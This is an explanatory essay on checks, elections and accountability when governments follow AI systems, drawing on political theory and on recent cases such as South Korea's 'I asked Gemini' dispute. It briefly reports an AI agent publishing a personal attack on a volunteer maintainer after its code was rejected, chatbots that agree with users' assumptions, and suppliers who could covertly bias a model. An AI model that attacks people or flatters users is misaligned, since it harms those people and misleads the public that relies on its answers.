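# Checks and balances, elections and accountability in a government that takes direction from an AI system

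## What does it mean for a government to take direction from an AI system?

Governments have used computers to work out taxes and benefits for decades. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* (2026) describes how language models, the technology behind chatbots, can now draft official letters, summarise records and turn a policy into operating instructions for staff. Ministers and officials can also ask such a system what they ought to do, and some now do so in public. Albania's government gave one the title of minister.

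Elected governments have to answer to voters, parliaments, courts and auditors for what they do. Those arrangements developed around decisions made by people. If an AI system's output settles a decision instead, someone still has to explain it and someone has to be able to reverse it. No elected government is known to run on an AI system's orders, so much of the discussion still relies on reasoning from older institutions and small cases.

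AI direction means that an AI system's output determines what a government does. Its four degrees range from consultation, where the output determines very little, through routine adoption and delegated decision, to a legal duty to follow the output, where it determines everything.

### One hospital, four degrees

In a hypothetical case, a health minister has the legal power to close hospitals and must decide whether to close a small one in the coastal town of Westhaven.

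In consultation, the minister asks an AI system whether to close the hospital, and also asks the local doctors, the finance ministry and the mayor. The system's output favours closure. The minister weighs it against the other advice and closes the hospital. The minister has made the decision and takes the blame for it, just as if the system's advice had come from a firm of consultants.

Now suppose that the ministry has run every closure through the same system for three years, the minister has signed all forty of its recommendations, and nobody redoes the analysis any more. This is routine adoption. The minister still formally makes each decision and is legally responsible for it, but in practice the system's output determines it. Some of the blame will probably fall on the official who forwarded the file, for missing an error that nobody gave them time to look for.

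This comes from what researchers call automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Participants in *Fault Lines* (2026), a study of the UK public sector, saw it in public servants around them. One described a social worker who used Microsoft's Copilot to summarise an assessment and found that the summary described something completely different. Her client might have got the wrong care plan if she had not read it. This is a single anecdote, and the check worked because she read the summary, a habit that wears off after forty good recommendations.

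The government could also stop requiring a minister's signature. Under a delegated decision, a regulation gives the system the power to close hospitals, and Westhaven receives its closure notice without any minister having opened the file. No person decided that Westhaven should lose its hospital, though residents can still blame the minister for giving the power away, the agency that chose the data, or the supplier (the company or agency that builds, hosts or updates the system).

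Finally, parliament might pass an act that requires the minister to close every hospital on the system's list. A minister who thinks the list is wrong about Westhaven would then break the law by keeping that hospital open. Because parliament has made the list binding, the minister can truthfully claim to have had no choice. The blame belongs to the legislators who voted for the act, some of whom may have left office by the time the hospital closes.

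Consultation and routine adoption look the same from the outside, because in both cases people see a recommendation and a minister's signature. A government has to publish a regulation or pass an act to delegate the decision or create a legal duty, which gives the opposition and the press something specific to challenge. But it can gradually come to adopt recommendations routinely without anyone choosing to. Routine adoption therefore probably deserves the most suspicion, even though it leaves the minister's legal powers unchanged.

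### Why the same system can give different answers

The ministry's system today would most likely be a language model, a program trained on a very large amount of text to estimate how likely each possible next token (a word or piece of a word) is in a passage. The program picks a token, adds it to the passage and repeats. The pick is random but favours likelier tokens, as *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025) explains, and a setting called temperature controls how random it is. At temperature zero the program should always pick the likeliest token and so give the same answer every time, but in practice it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that one model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. The answers varied because computers round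 numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions can slightly change the result, and that order depends on how many other requests the server is handling.

Such variation can be harmless. The Feynman texts first differed over his birthplace, which 992 of them gave as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The engineers also eliminated the variation by rewriting the software, which then produced 1,000 identical texts but ran more slowly. Changing the question has a larger effect. In *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026), a small and now dated OpenAI model produced distinct texts in about 24% of runs when the researchers repeated a question exactly, and in 57% when they altered it. These figures measure differences in wording, which need not mean different conclusions.

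An update by the supplier can also change the conclusion outright, as can a change to the system prompt, the standing instructions that an operator gives a model before any user's question. Adding one sentence about protecting coastal towns might keep Westhaven's hospital open, so whoever writes that sentence holds some of the minister's power.

### The democratic chain and its checks

In a parliamentary democracy, authority passes down a chain. *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, a comparison of 17 West European countries, divides this chain into four steps: from voters to members of parliament, from parliament to the prime minister and cabinet, from the cabinet to individual ministers, and from ministers to civil servants, many of whom work in agencies. Each step is a delegation, a transfer of decisions to someone else. Accountability runs in the opposite direction.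 A hospital agency, for example, answers to the minister, the minister to parliament, and members of parliament to the voters.

Political scientists call accountability to voters vertical accountability. It works chiefly through elections. O'Donnell (1998), in *Horizontal Accountability in New Democracies*, pointed out that elections happen only periodically and that it is unclear how well they discipline officials. Westhaven's next election may be three years away, and its voters will also be thinking about taxes and schools.

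The other kind is horizontal accountability, which runs between state bodies. O'Donnell says it depends on agencies that have the legal power, will and independence to oversee and punish unlawful conduct elsewhere in the state. Courts exercise it through judicial review, their power to decide whether a government act is lawful and annul it if not. Parliaments, auditors and ombudsmen exercise it too. O'Donnell adds that state bodies of this kind seldom achieve much alone. An auditor who finds that the closure list rests on bad figures can publish the finding, but a court or parliament usually has to act on it. Lührmann, Marquardt and Mechkova (2020), in *Constraining Governments*, add a "diagonal" kind for the media and civil society, which can expose a minister but depend on others to impose a penalty.

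None of this worked perfectly before AI. Strøm (2000), in an essay also called *Delegation and Accountability in Parliamentary Democracies*, lists ineffective accountability and a lack of transparency among the disadvantages of parliamentary government. Nobody can supervise every administrative act, so democracies rely on rules, records, reviews and procedures for challenging a decision. Governments have started to extend this approach to AI through impact assessments, public registers and logging requirements. *AI Governance under Political Turnover* argues that stable, repeatable checks also have a drawback, because later politicians can study and probe them from inside the state.

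### Can an AI system be accountable?

An AI system that advises or replaces a minister seems to add another link to the chain of delegation, but it creates a problem for accountability back up that chain. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgment, and the actor may face consequences. Some scholars would leave consequences out of the definition, but Bovens includes them because, without at least the possibility of them, the actor is only supplying information. They can be informal, such as having to explain oneself in front of television cameras. By this definition, a ministry that published every question it put to its AI system would be transparent,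 but it would not be accountable until someone had to answer for the system's replies.

A parliamentary committee might summon the system that picked Westhaven. Accountability in Bovens's sense needs an actor, and he has officials and organisations in mind. Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026) argue in *No One to Blame* that being accountable is a status that institutions confer, like a company directorship, which nobody acquires just by knowing a great deal about the company. A parliament could give software the title, but the status presupposes a holder who can justify conduct, submit to judgment and face consequences, and the title does not supply those abilities. The system also has no obligation to the committee. It produces text for anyone with access, and the ministry or the supplier could replace the model the night before the hearing.

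The system does better at explaining itself and answering questions. It can produce a justification for the closure in seconds and respond to follow-up questions all day. But a justification generated after the event may be a good argument for closing the hospital without being a record of what led to the original output, and the system may give different reasons if asked the same question tomorrow. Schmitz and Bryson (2025), in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies*, favour a more modest test, in which people compare what went into the system with what came out, without examining how it got from one to the other. The committee could judge whether the advice was sound by checking whether the patient numbers were right and how far away the next emergency ward is, though a person would still have to justify acting on that advice.

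The committee can also pass judgment on the system, but nothing resembling a penalty follows. The system holds no office, so nobody can dismiss it in disgrace, and it has no liberty or pension to lose. Bryson (2018), in *AI & Global Governance*, argued that the law deters people because losing status, liberty or property makes them suffer, and that an AI with legal personality would be "the ultimate shell company".

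The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist Jeff Sanders have proposed modification, disconnection and deletion as penalties for artificial agents. Schmitz and Bryson reply that these are take-downs, and that nobody calls swatting a fly a way of holding it responsible. Retraining does change a system's behaviour, which is a large part of what punishment is for, but they answer that operators can remove any such response as easily as they put it in. This seems right for government, because much of the value of accountability comes before the hearing. Bovens notes that many actors foresee a forum's verdict and adjust their policies in advance. For example, a minister who fears a hearing may check the Westhaven file more carefully.

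How much this matters depends on the people around the system. Nguyen and colleagues argue that some combinations of people, software and institutions make accountability impossible, however hard anyone tries. Schmitz and Bryson blame design, arguing that when responsibility is lost in what they call an "ethics sink", someone built or bought the arrangement that way. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Nguyen and colleagues accept that changing the arrangement can restore accountability. Nguyen and colleagues drew on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, and Schmitz and Bryson drew on the theory of bureaucracy, so neither position rests on measurements of a government.

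Parliaments already have a way to assign responsibility for decisions with no obvious author, a difficulty Bovens calls the problem of many hands. Governments usually hold the person at the top responsible for everything done below. Under that rule, the health minister answers for the AI system as for a junior clerk. The rule works when the minister consults the system or routinely adopts its advice, and it can cover decisions delegated to the system if parliament insists. It fails when the law requires the minister to follow the system, because the minister is then formally responsible but has no authority to intervene.

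### Actual and perceived direction

A forum also has to know whom to summon. Perceived direction is a widespread public belief that a government follows an AI system, whether or not it does. What the public believes may differ from what the government does, and each combination of the two creates a different problem.

| | The public believes that an AI system directs the government | The public believes that people decide |
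|---|---|---|
| **An AI system does direct the government** | *Open direction.* Voters know what to contest, but ministers can point to a system that nobody can punish. | *Hidden direction.* Voters, courts and auditors question people about reasons that did not produce the decision. Errors in the system go unnoticed. |
| **People do decide** | *Imagined direction.* Ministers can pass off their own choices as the machine's. Citizens stop arguing with officials who could still change their minds. | *Ordinary government.* The old faults remain: many hands, weak auditors, infrequent elections. |

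An AI system's direction is easiest to hide when officials routinely adopt its recommendations, because there is no regulation for anyone to read. Westhaven's residents would spend months lobbying a minister, unaware that the AI system now makes the decision.

Imagined direction can do as much damage as real direction. Suppose the minister closed Westhaven to spare a hospital in a marginal constituency, and let people think the computer picked it. An ethics sink works even if the machine only appears to decide. Nguyen and colleagues examine an incident that gives some idea of how readily people accept that appearance. An AI agent running on the open-source tool OpenClaw offered code to a widely used programming library and, when the code was rejected, published a personal attack on one of the library's volunteer maintainers. The agent's human operator stayed unidentified for over a week.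 The volunteer estimated that about a quarter of the online comments he saw took the agent's side, mostly in discussions that linked directly to the agent's blog. This is one man's impression of a quarrel among programmers, but it suggests that whom people hold responsible depends a good deal on what they see first. Governments face the same confusion, and South Korea has already had a public dispute over Google's Gemini model.

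Open direction at least lets voters hold the right people responsible. But if Westhaven's voters help remove the minister, the successor inherits the system and the supplier's contract, and the next closure will come from the same list until someone changes the rules.

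## Can a government that follows an AI be legitimate if it governs well?

Suppose the health ministry's system makes good decisions. Five years after it began choosing hospitals to close, waiting times are down, fewer patients die on the way to an emergency ward, and even Westhaven's mayor admits in private that the closure made sense. A resident may still ask what gave the system, or the minister who signs whatever it recommends, the right to decide.

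A government is legitimate if it has the right to impose its decisions on people. John Danaher, in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), sorts theories of legitimacy into three groups. Pure instrumentalists judge a procedure only by its results, so their answer is yes. Pure proceduralists care about the procedure itself, such as whether the people affected can understand it and contribute. On mixed views, both matter. Danaher holds a mixed view because he thinks each pure view has odd implications. If only results mattered, a court could legitimately abuse witnesses whenever that made its verdicts more accurate. A respectful process that kept producing terrible decisions would also be legitimate if only procedure mattered.

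### The case for following the system

Danaher is pessimistic about government by algorithm, but he makes much of the case for it. For example, understaffed tax agencies miss connections between different sets of financial records that software could find by searching them all. He also discusses the legal scholar Tal Zarsky's argument that automation can protect minorities by limiting the discretion of biased officials. Zarsky suspects that some of the unease about automation comes from a privileged majority that could count on human officials to favour it. Danaher doesn't fully endorse Zarsky's argument, because designers can build their own biases into the software.

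A similar argument applies to corruption. A language model has no relatives in the construction business and doesn't need campaign money, but its supplier or the person who writes its system prompt might. Bribery could become rarer but more damaging, because one bribe could influence all forty closures. Consistency has the same drawback, since a system that applies the same rule to every case also repeats any mistake in that rule.

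Ministers already defer to experts. Few health ministers could redo their own economists' analysis of Westhaven, and nobody thinks this makes them illegitimate. Danaher replies that such deference is a compromise, and that a wider gap in understanding between experts and citizens could make it a worse one. This reply concedes quite a lot, because it makes following an AI a more severe case of something democracies already tolerate.

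The best philosophical support probably comes from Joseph Raz's "service conception" of authority, which holds that an authority is legitimate when following its directives helps people act on reasons they already have. The health minister already has reason to save as many lives as the budget allows. If she would save more by following the list than by using her own judgment, Raz's test seems to favour the list. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) considers Raz's theory, among others, in relation to government by superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

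It is hard to know when that condition holds. Daniel Viehoff argues in *Authority and Expertise* that citizens normally either have no reason to adopt a policy of obeying experts or have reason to obey different ones, so no expert has general authority over everyone. His argument may also apply to AI systems. Voters who disagree about whether Westhaven's emergency ward matters more than a new scanner in the capital may also trust different companies' models, and a model's high score on a mathematics test won't settle that disagreement.

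### Why being right does not make one boss

In *Democratic Authority* (2007), David Estlund grants that some political decisions are better than others and that some people know better than others what should be done. But he argues that it doesn't follow that those people should rule. He calls this inference the "expert/boss fallacy" and replies, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" Even an expert doctor's right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

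His argument has two premises:

1. A justification for political power must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. "Qualified" leaves out the crazy and the vicious but includes many people who are merely mistaken.
2. Some people with qualified views will doubt any claim that a particular group knows best.

Estlund concludes that even real expertise does not by itself give anyone authority. In his example, even if the pope has direct access to God's will, it does not follow that a state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

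The argument applies easily to software. A Westhaven resident who doubts that the system understands winter traffic on the coast road is neither crazy nor vicious, so the ministry needs a better answer than that the system is clever. The second premise is weaker for narrow forecasts. If the system had publicly predicted emergency admissions accurately for ten years, it might be hard to reasonably doubt its next prediction. But a forecast can't settle how much a longer ambulance ride in Westhaven should count against shorter queues elsewhere.

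Estlund wrote in Cato Unbound's *On Bosses* (2006) that he did not rule out legitimate bosses, but that "because I know best" was not a sufficient reason for being one. The economist Bryan Caplan objected in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that knowing best seems a much better reason than "because there are more of us". He also suspected that Estlund's test of acceptability came close to assuming democracy in order to defend it.

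Caplan has a point, because reasonable people can object to majority rule too. Estlund replies that democracy does not require anyone to accept that some citizens are wiser than others, and that it still does better than flipping a coin. He compares it to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials are reasonably good at finding the truth. He conjectures that no undemocratic arrangement would serve justice better in a way that all qualified views could accept. That conjecture would be harder to defend if an AI system's record became very good and very public.

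The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that uninformed and irrational people should not be allowed to vote, as Caplan explains in *Epistocracy and the Anti-Authority Tenet*. Perhaps ignorance can disqualify people from a share in power even if knowledge doesn't entitle anyone to it. But an argument for excluding bad voters doesn't show why software should take their place.

### Understanding the decision

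Danaher models his argument on Estlund's but is more concerned with whether people can understand and take part in decisions. By "algocracy" he means a system in which algorithms gather and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit what the people inside it can do. Nothing needs to seize power. His argument is short:

1. Legitimate decision-making procedures must allow people to participate in them and comprehend them.
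2. Increasing reliance on algorithmic systems limits both participation and comprehension.
3. Therefore this reliance threatens the legitimacy of those procedures.

Danaher uses an Amazon warehouse as an illustration. Software assigns each new item to whatever shelf space is free, so unrelated goods sit side by side and workers can find them only by following a route the software plots. The workers know the arrangement saves space and time, but they couldn't run the warehouse without the software. Danaher fears that public decision-making could gradually become like this as governments adopt useful systems one by one.

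Danaher says that respecting citizens as equals means letting them examine the factors behind a decision that binds them. He doesn't ask that they follow every calculation, but he thinks they need more than a rough understanding, such as knowing that a tax program picks out likely evaders. Developers could try to build more understandable systems, but he expects trade secrets, machine learning and layers of interacting programs to make this difficult.

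Language models complicate the second premise, since they can explain a hospital closure in plain English to anyone who asks. But a resident could understand an explanation produced after the fact and still not know why the hospital closed. Danaher also considered giving every citizen a private AI assistant to make sense of official algorithms, which chatbots have since made a fairly ordinary idea. He worried that people would defer to the assistant.

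How much understanding a town loses also depends on how much it had before. A closure list with published figures might be easier to examine than a private deal between two ministers. Danaher's own view of legitimacy is mixed, so better results and less bias count in the system's favour. His argument gives a reason to think something valuable is at risk, but it doesn't prove that a government following an AI is illegitimate.

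### Good use of power is not enough

*Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) summarises the philosopher Seth Lazar's approach as three questions about power: who exercises it, how, and for what ends. Westhaven's falling death rate helps answer only the third. In *Automatic Authorities* (2024), Lazar argues that even if AI systems resembling today's could govern well, they very likely could not do so legitimately and with proper authority.

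His reason, given in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022), is that illegitimate power threatens people's equality and their collective self-determination even when it is used wisely. So the residents need a good argument for closing their hospital, and they also need to be able to see that the right body used its power in the right way. In *Governing the Algorithmic City* (2024), he doubts that the most powerful AI systems could meet this publicity requirement, because they are so hard to understand. He also asks what democratic authorisation the companies have for building them at all.

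Lazar adds the practical claim that illegitimate power is unlikely to be used wisely for long. If he is right, the ministry's five good years are weaker evidence than they seem, because they may have depended on officials who still remembered how to check the figures.

### What changes if voters choose it?

Suppose a party promises in its manifesto to follow a named AI system on hospital closures, explains how the system works, and wins 52% of the vote.

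This answers much of Estlund's objection, because the minister can now say "because you elected me to do this" instead of "because the system knows best". The other 48% haven't agreed to anything, but Estlund's theory doesn't require them to. He accepts that most people never consent to their state's authority, but argues that democratic laws bind them anyway because they would be wrong to refuse consent to a fair procedure that tends to reach reasonably good decisions.

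The objection applies again if the elected politicians stop thinking for themselves. Estlund says jury trials would lose the quality their authority depends on if jurors made little effort. A parliament that approves forty recommendations without scrutiny resembles a jury that reads out a verdict supplied by a machine. The verdict may be more accurate than the jury's own, but if a defendant asks why it binds her, the answer is again the machine's expertise, even if a human signed the verdict.

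The election does less to answer Danaher's argument. Voting is a form of participation, but it happens once, and Westhaven's residents still have only the rough understanding that he considers inadequate. A defender could reply that patients accept anaesthetics they don't understand, but patients accept them for themselves, whereas the 52% accepted an obscure procedure on everyone's behalf. The election also only partly answers Lazar's question about who exercises power, since the voters chose the party but not the supplier's engineers or whoever writes the system prompt.

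### May one majority bind the next?

Voters who choose to follow an AI system must also be able to reverse that choice. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that legitimacy depends on conditional authorisation, such as elections, among people who are roughly equal. If citizens came to regard a system as superintelligent, nobody would feel qualified to resist its judgment, and the authorisation would in effect become unconditional. Elections would still take place, but voters might not take seriously a candidate who promised to overrule the system.

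Whether a later majority can undo the rule depends on how the first majority enacted it. If it is an ordinary act of parliament, a later parliament can repeal it. Under the United Kingdom's traditional doctrine, no parliament can bind its successors. Constitutions do bind later majorities, often by requiring a supermajority for amendments, and a few principles in Germany's constitution cannot be amended at all.

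The usual defence of entrenching free elections and basic rights is that they keep later voters able to govern themselves. That defence doesn't apply to a constitutional duty to follow an AI, which would take decisions away from those voters. Supporters of the duty could point instead to independent central banks, which keep interest rates away from politicians who might cut them before an election. This is a fair argument for insulating a narrow decision with an agreed aim. It is much weaker for hospitals, where people disagree about the aim, and weaker still if later voters can't change the mandate. Someone who was twelve at the time of the vote never consented to the mandate, and even those who voted for it haven't agreed to every future decision, just as a patient who agrees to one operation hasn't agreed to all later ones.

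A majority can also bind its successors without amending the constitution. If the ministry dismisses the analysts who used to assess hospitals, the next government can ignore the list but will have nobody to write another.

### What people accept

*Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) uses a survey experiment to study how this kind of dependence affects public opinion. Some participants read a description of how people currently perform a government task in taxation, welfare or bail. Others read about the benefits of using AI for it, in some cases with a warning that the state might lose its own capacity to do the work, that people might be unable to contest the decisions fully, or that the decisions might be hard to assess. The researchers expected participants who read only about the benefits to trust government more than those who read about the human version. They expected the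 warnings to lower trust, support for AI and people's sense of control. Measuring trust and control separately is useful because people could trust a more efficient welfare office and still feel they had less control over it.

Another experiment suggests that AI can also help people accept decisions they dislike. *AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, 2026) describes a system in which an AI interviewed people about their experiences of policy issues, and an interactive display showed those experiences beside the predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who used the display saw the decisions as more legitimate, and it increased their trust and their understanding of other people's views.

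That is encouraging for consultation, but the AI in this experiment helped the losing side hear from other people and did not replace the people deciding. Neither design compares a human decision, an AI decision and a joint decision on the same policy, so neither can show how much legitimacy a government would lose by following an AI. Aiming for perceived legitimacy is also risky, because a display that reconciled people in Westhaven to a sensible closure might work just as well for a corrupt one.

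### The November 2026 dispute

The leaders of AI companies argued over a larger version of the same question in November 2026. In *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios that many people inside Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, thought humanity should hand some decisions to superintelligent AI. They argue from results that people should drive much less once self-driving cars are statistically safer than human drivers, and that refusing to hand over control becomes irrational or even unethical once AI can prevent disasters better than anyone. Mills cited a February interview in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said of "life-critical, safety-critical cases" that "we really want to turn it over". Amodei has also said that people will want to stay in charge in many cases even if they decide worse.

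Rivals objected in public. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, rejected a "handover" of society, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he wanted people to have agency over the future. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, calls the expectation of a handover a "silent consensus". According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he thinks people in the industry share it because a handover seems inevitable to them, whether or not they think it good. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes one such person, an unnamed developer at a large AI company, who said that rule by a hopefully benevolent AI was not his preferred outcome but that he couldn't see any other. Even if a handover were inevitable, that would not give anyone a right to rule.

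Amodei replied on the day of the Axios report that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will, but Axios stood by its report. *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he called handing governance to AI "a terrible idea". He distinguished this from letting AI complete tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, on which his views are mixed. *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) quotes him accusing rivals of repeating slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with his criticism of the slogans. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) notes that Altman had also used the phrase "terrible idea" about a gradual handover earlier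 that month.

Outside the companies, opinions of the denial varied. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements but argued that the companies have no workable alternative to a handover if they build superintelligence. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objected, much as Lazar had, that nobody had voted for the companies' project.

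Publicly, the executives agree that AI should not govern. It is harder to say where they disagree, because the difference between governing and completing a task is unclear. Closing Westhaven's hospital is a safety-critical decision that a system could analyse in much the same way as road deaths, but it is also the sort of decision people elect governments to make. The comparison with self-driving cars works best where everyone wants the same thing, such as fewer crashes. Westhaven and the capital both want fewer deaths, but they may disagree about how much farther people in a coastal town should travel to achieve that.

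## How can the public tell who is steering?

Voters can object to a government's reliance on an AI system only if they know about it, and much of what they know comes from leaders who choose to tell them. In October 2026 South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Gemini, Google's chatbot, to defend one of his decisions. Within hours his opponents published answers of their own.

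### "I asked Gemini"

On 2 October South Korea abolished its prosecutors' office and set up the Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service. Lee wanted the heads of both new bodies at cabinet meetings, and he had been calling in other agency heads since around the turn of the year. This broke with custom. According to 观察者网's *事关国政，李在明：我问过AI了* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the Korean newspaper Chosun Ilbo, no prosecutor general had attended a cabinet meeting in the 25 years from 2000, and the national police chief had attended only three times.

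Kim Ji-yong, the first head of the investigation agency, attended the cabinet meeting of 20 October. *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026) reports that the opposition objected because his agency might have to investigate the president or the ruling party. The next morning, Lee replied on X with a post headed "I asked Gemini".

The answer Lee posted called the objection "sophistry". It relied on the Government Organization Act and on the constitution, which gives executive power to a government headed by the president. NewsTomato's *AI에 물어봤다…중수청장 회의 배석 불가는 억지* (2026) cites Article 12(4) of the act, which lets the prime minister designate agency heads to attend cabinet and speak about their own work. In a separate post, Lee promised not to direct individual investigations.

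Opposition politicians then asked Gemini too. *李 질문엔 “궤변”이라던 제미나이, 나경원이 물었더니* (2026), in the Korean business daily 이데일리, reports that by early afternoon Na Kyung-won of the main opposition People Power Party had received the opposite answer. It described presidential supervision as a possible threat to investigators' neutrality, and she accused President Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question". Her colleague Kim Jae-won asked whether attendance could undermine confidence in investigators, and received a warning that it could. Another colleague quoted Gemini at a parliamentary audit. The party's leader asked about Lee's corruption trials, on hold since he took office, and announced that Gemini had answered that they should resume. Lee Jun-seok, a former leader of the smaller Reform Party, wrote, "why not just replace the president with Gemini?"

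The president's communications secretary, Sung Ki-hong, answered on 22 October, telling reporters that Lee "was not asking AI about how to govern" and had only checked facts about the law. Sung also pointed out that Lee had made the same argument at a cabinet meeting on 13 October (박, 2026, *靑 “대통령, AI에 국정 기대는 것 아냐… 법률·헌법 팩트 찾는 도구로 쓴 것뿐”*). Lee said he had quoted Gemini to show how weak the criticism was, and had not needed it to find the answer.

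### What the Korean episode proves

The rival answers conflict less than the politicians claimed. Lee asked whether the agency heads may attend, while Kim Jae-won asked whether their attendance might damage confidence. A careful lawyer could answer yes to both, because Article 12(4) permits attendance but doesn't make it wise. When the Chosun Ilbo asked Gemini whether the practice was "right", the reply was that it was unusual and that such officials did not in principle belong at cabinet. So part of what people called bias came from asking a political question instead of a legal one.

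Rewording a question can also change the answer. *Stop saying these things about AI* (Lim, 2026), a column in the Korea Herald, explains that suppliers tune chatbots to satisfy the user, so the chatbots tend to agree with the assumptions in a question. Someone who asks why a claim is far-fetched will probably get reasons why it is. But the Korean politicians' questions differed in several ways at once, and they asked them at different times from different accounts. Chance may also have contributed, since the same question can get different answers. One contrary answer therefore shows that Lee's result was fragile, but not that he rigged it.

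The episode also shows how disclosure helps the public check a claim. Lee named the chatbot and published its output, so anyone with a phone could quickly test what he said. The answer cited specific articles, which people could look up without a chatbot. If he had consulted Gemini privately and presented its argument as his own, critics could still have disputed its legal reasoning, but they couldn't have checked where it came from.

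The post doesn't show that an AI set policy. Lee had been inviting agency heads for most of a year, he had defended the practice in public on 13 October, and Kim Ji-yong had already attended a cabinet meeting when the post appeared. Lee seems to have decided first and looked for support afterwards, though these dates can't rule out an earlier private question to Gemini. That would not count even as consultation in the sense of the Westhaven example, where the minister asks before deciding.

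Still, President Lee did much to create the impression he then had to deny. Sung argued that the legal facts were so clear that anyone could confirm them by asking Gemini. If so, Lee could have quoted the act. Lim points out that South Korea has ministries that interpret statutes and plenty of constitutional scholars, and that Lee's post made it look as though nobody had consulted them. Lim doubts that the decision was actually made that way. This is a case of perceived direction, and Lee's opponents had an obvious interest in encouraging that perception.

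### What other leaders have told the public

Donald Trump has chosen to say almost nothing about how he uses AI. When reporters aboard Air Force One asked him in September 2026 about his personal use, he replied, "I use AI. Yes, I do" (Han, 2026, *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling*). When they asked how, he said, "Well, I don't want to tell you that." The public can't tell whether he uses it to make pictures or to decide on tariffs. Some members of Congress have been more open. For example, Senator Tommy Tuberville told The Washington Post that he asks ChatGPT about Medicare and Medicaid during long drives.

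In August 2025, Ulf Kristersson, then Sweden's prime minister, told the newspaper Dagens Industri that he used AI tools "quite often", if only for a second opinion. *AI in government?* (Thanh Danh, 2025) quotes his examples of what he asks: "What have others done? And should we think the complete opposite?" Critics objected, and UNN's *We didn't vote for ChatGPT* takes its title from their complaint. A spokesperson said he did not enter sensitive information. Swedes learned that their prime minister consulted AI, but they couldn't examine his actual exchanges with it, so they could only argue about whether a prime minister should consult AI at all.

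In Britain, a journalist used freedom of information law, which gives people a right to see records that public bodies hold, to obtain the text of some of a minister's conversations with ChatGPT. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, had mentioned in an interview that he often had such conversations, and a reporter for New Scientist wondered whether the law would cover them. On 14 January 2025, Kyle's department, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), received a request for his whole history. DSIT's *FOI2025-00038* (2025) records that the department withheld everything because separating his official questions from his private ones in the exported file would cost more than the law requires a department to spend. But DSIT also told the requester how to narrow the request, and a new one arrived the same day. On 11 March, according to DSIT's *FOI2025-00120* (2025),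 the department released the prompts and responses from Kyle's use of ChatGPT as secretary of state.

The contents were fairly mild. Kyle had asked ChatGPT why small and medium-sized businesses were slow to adopt AI, and which podcasts he should appear on. *Technology secretary turns to AI for advice, FOI reveals* (Villegas, 2025) describes a ten-point reply to the first question that included data protection laws among the barriers. None of this shows that ChatGPT changed a policy, but someone could now compare its ten points with what the department later proposed.

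The release surprised experts because ministers' search histories had stayed private. The New World's *Will this stop politicians from using AI?* explains that the two are treated differently because a chatbot, unlike a web search, creates new information.

Kyle's records came out eight weeks after the first request, whereas Lee's answer came out immediately. But Kyle's records are better evidence in one respect, because he didn't pick out the flattering ones. A leader who publishes voluntarily can ask the same question several times and post the best result. There is no sign that Lee did this, but we can't rule it out from a single screenshot.

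### Five layers of control

Even a complete transcript contains only part of what determines an AI system's answer. People can influence the answer at five points, and the minister who asks the question may control only one.

| Layer | What it consists of | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The text a model learns from, and the ratings that teach it which answers people prefer | The supplier |
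| Behaviour rules | The supplier's policy on how its models should respond, for instance on disputed political questions | The supplier |
| System prompt | Standing instructions that precede the user's question | Whoever runs the service: the supplier for a public chatbot, often the ministry or a contractor for an official tool |
| Documents | Attached files, search results and stored notes about the user | Officials who pick the files, and whoever runs the search or memory function |
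| Question | The words that someone types | The minister or an aide |

Suppose Westhaven's health minister asks the model whether to close the hospital. If most of the studies in its training data come from large cities, its answers may underrate the problems of a coast road in winter, without anyone intending it. The supplier, or someone inside the company, could also deliberately bias the model, perhaps toward one party in a way that ordinary questions don't reveal.

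Behaviour rules work partly through training and partly through the system prompt. OpenAI publishes its rules as a "Model Spec", and Anthropic publishes a "constitution" for Claude. Such rules affect how a model answers a question like the Chosun Ilbo's. A model whose supplier wants it to set out both sides of a political dispute will answer differently from one whose supplier wants frank opinions, and a president could quote either answer as if it were neutral.

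An official can probably steer the system most easily through the documents it is given. Someone who leaves the winter traffic report out of the Westhaven file can change the recommendation without touching the software. Stored notes about the user can also change the answer. 观察者网 relays a complaint that chatbots tailor answers to a user's preferences and that Lee had quoted his answer without allowing for this. A minister who has spent months telling a chatbot about the need for savings may get advice that favours savings, while a resident who asks the same question from a new account would not.

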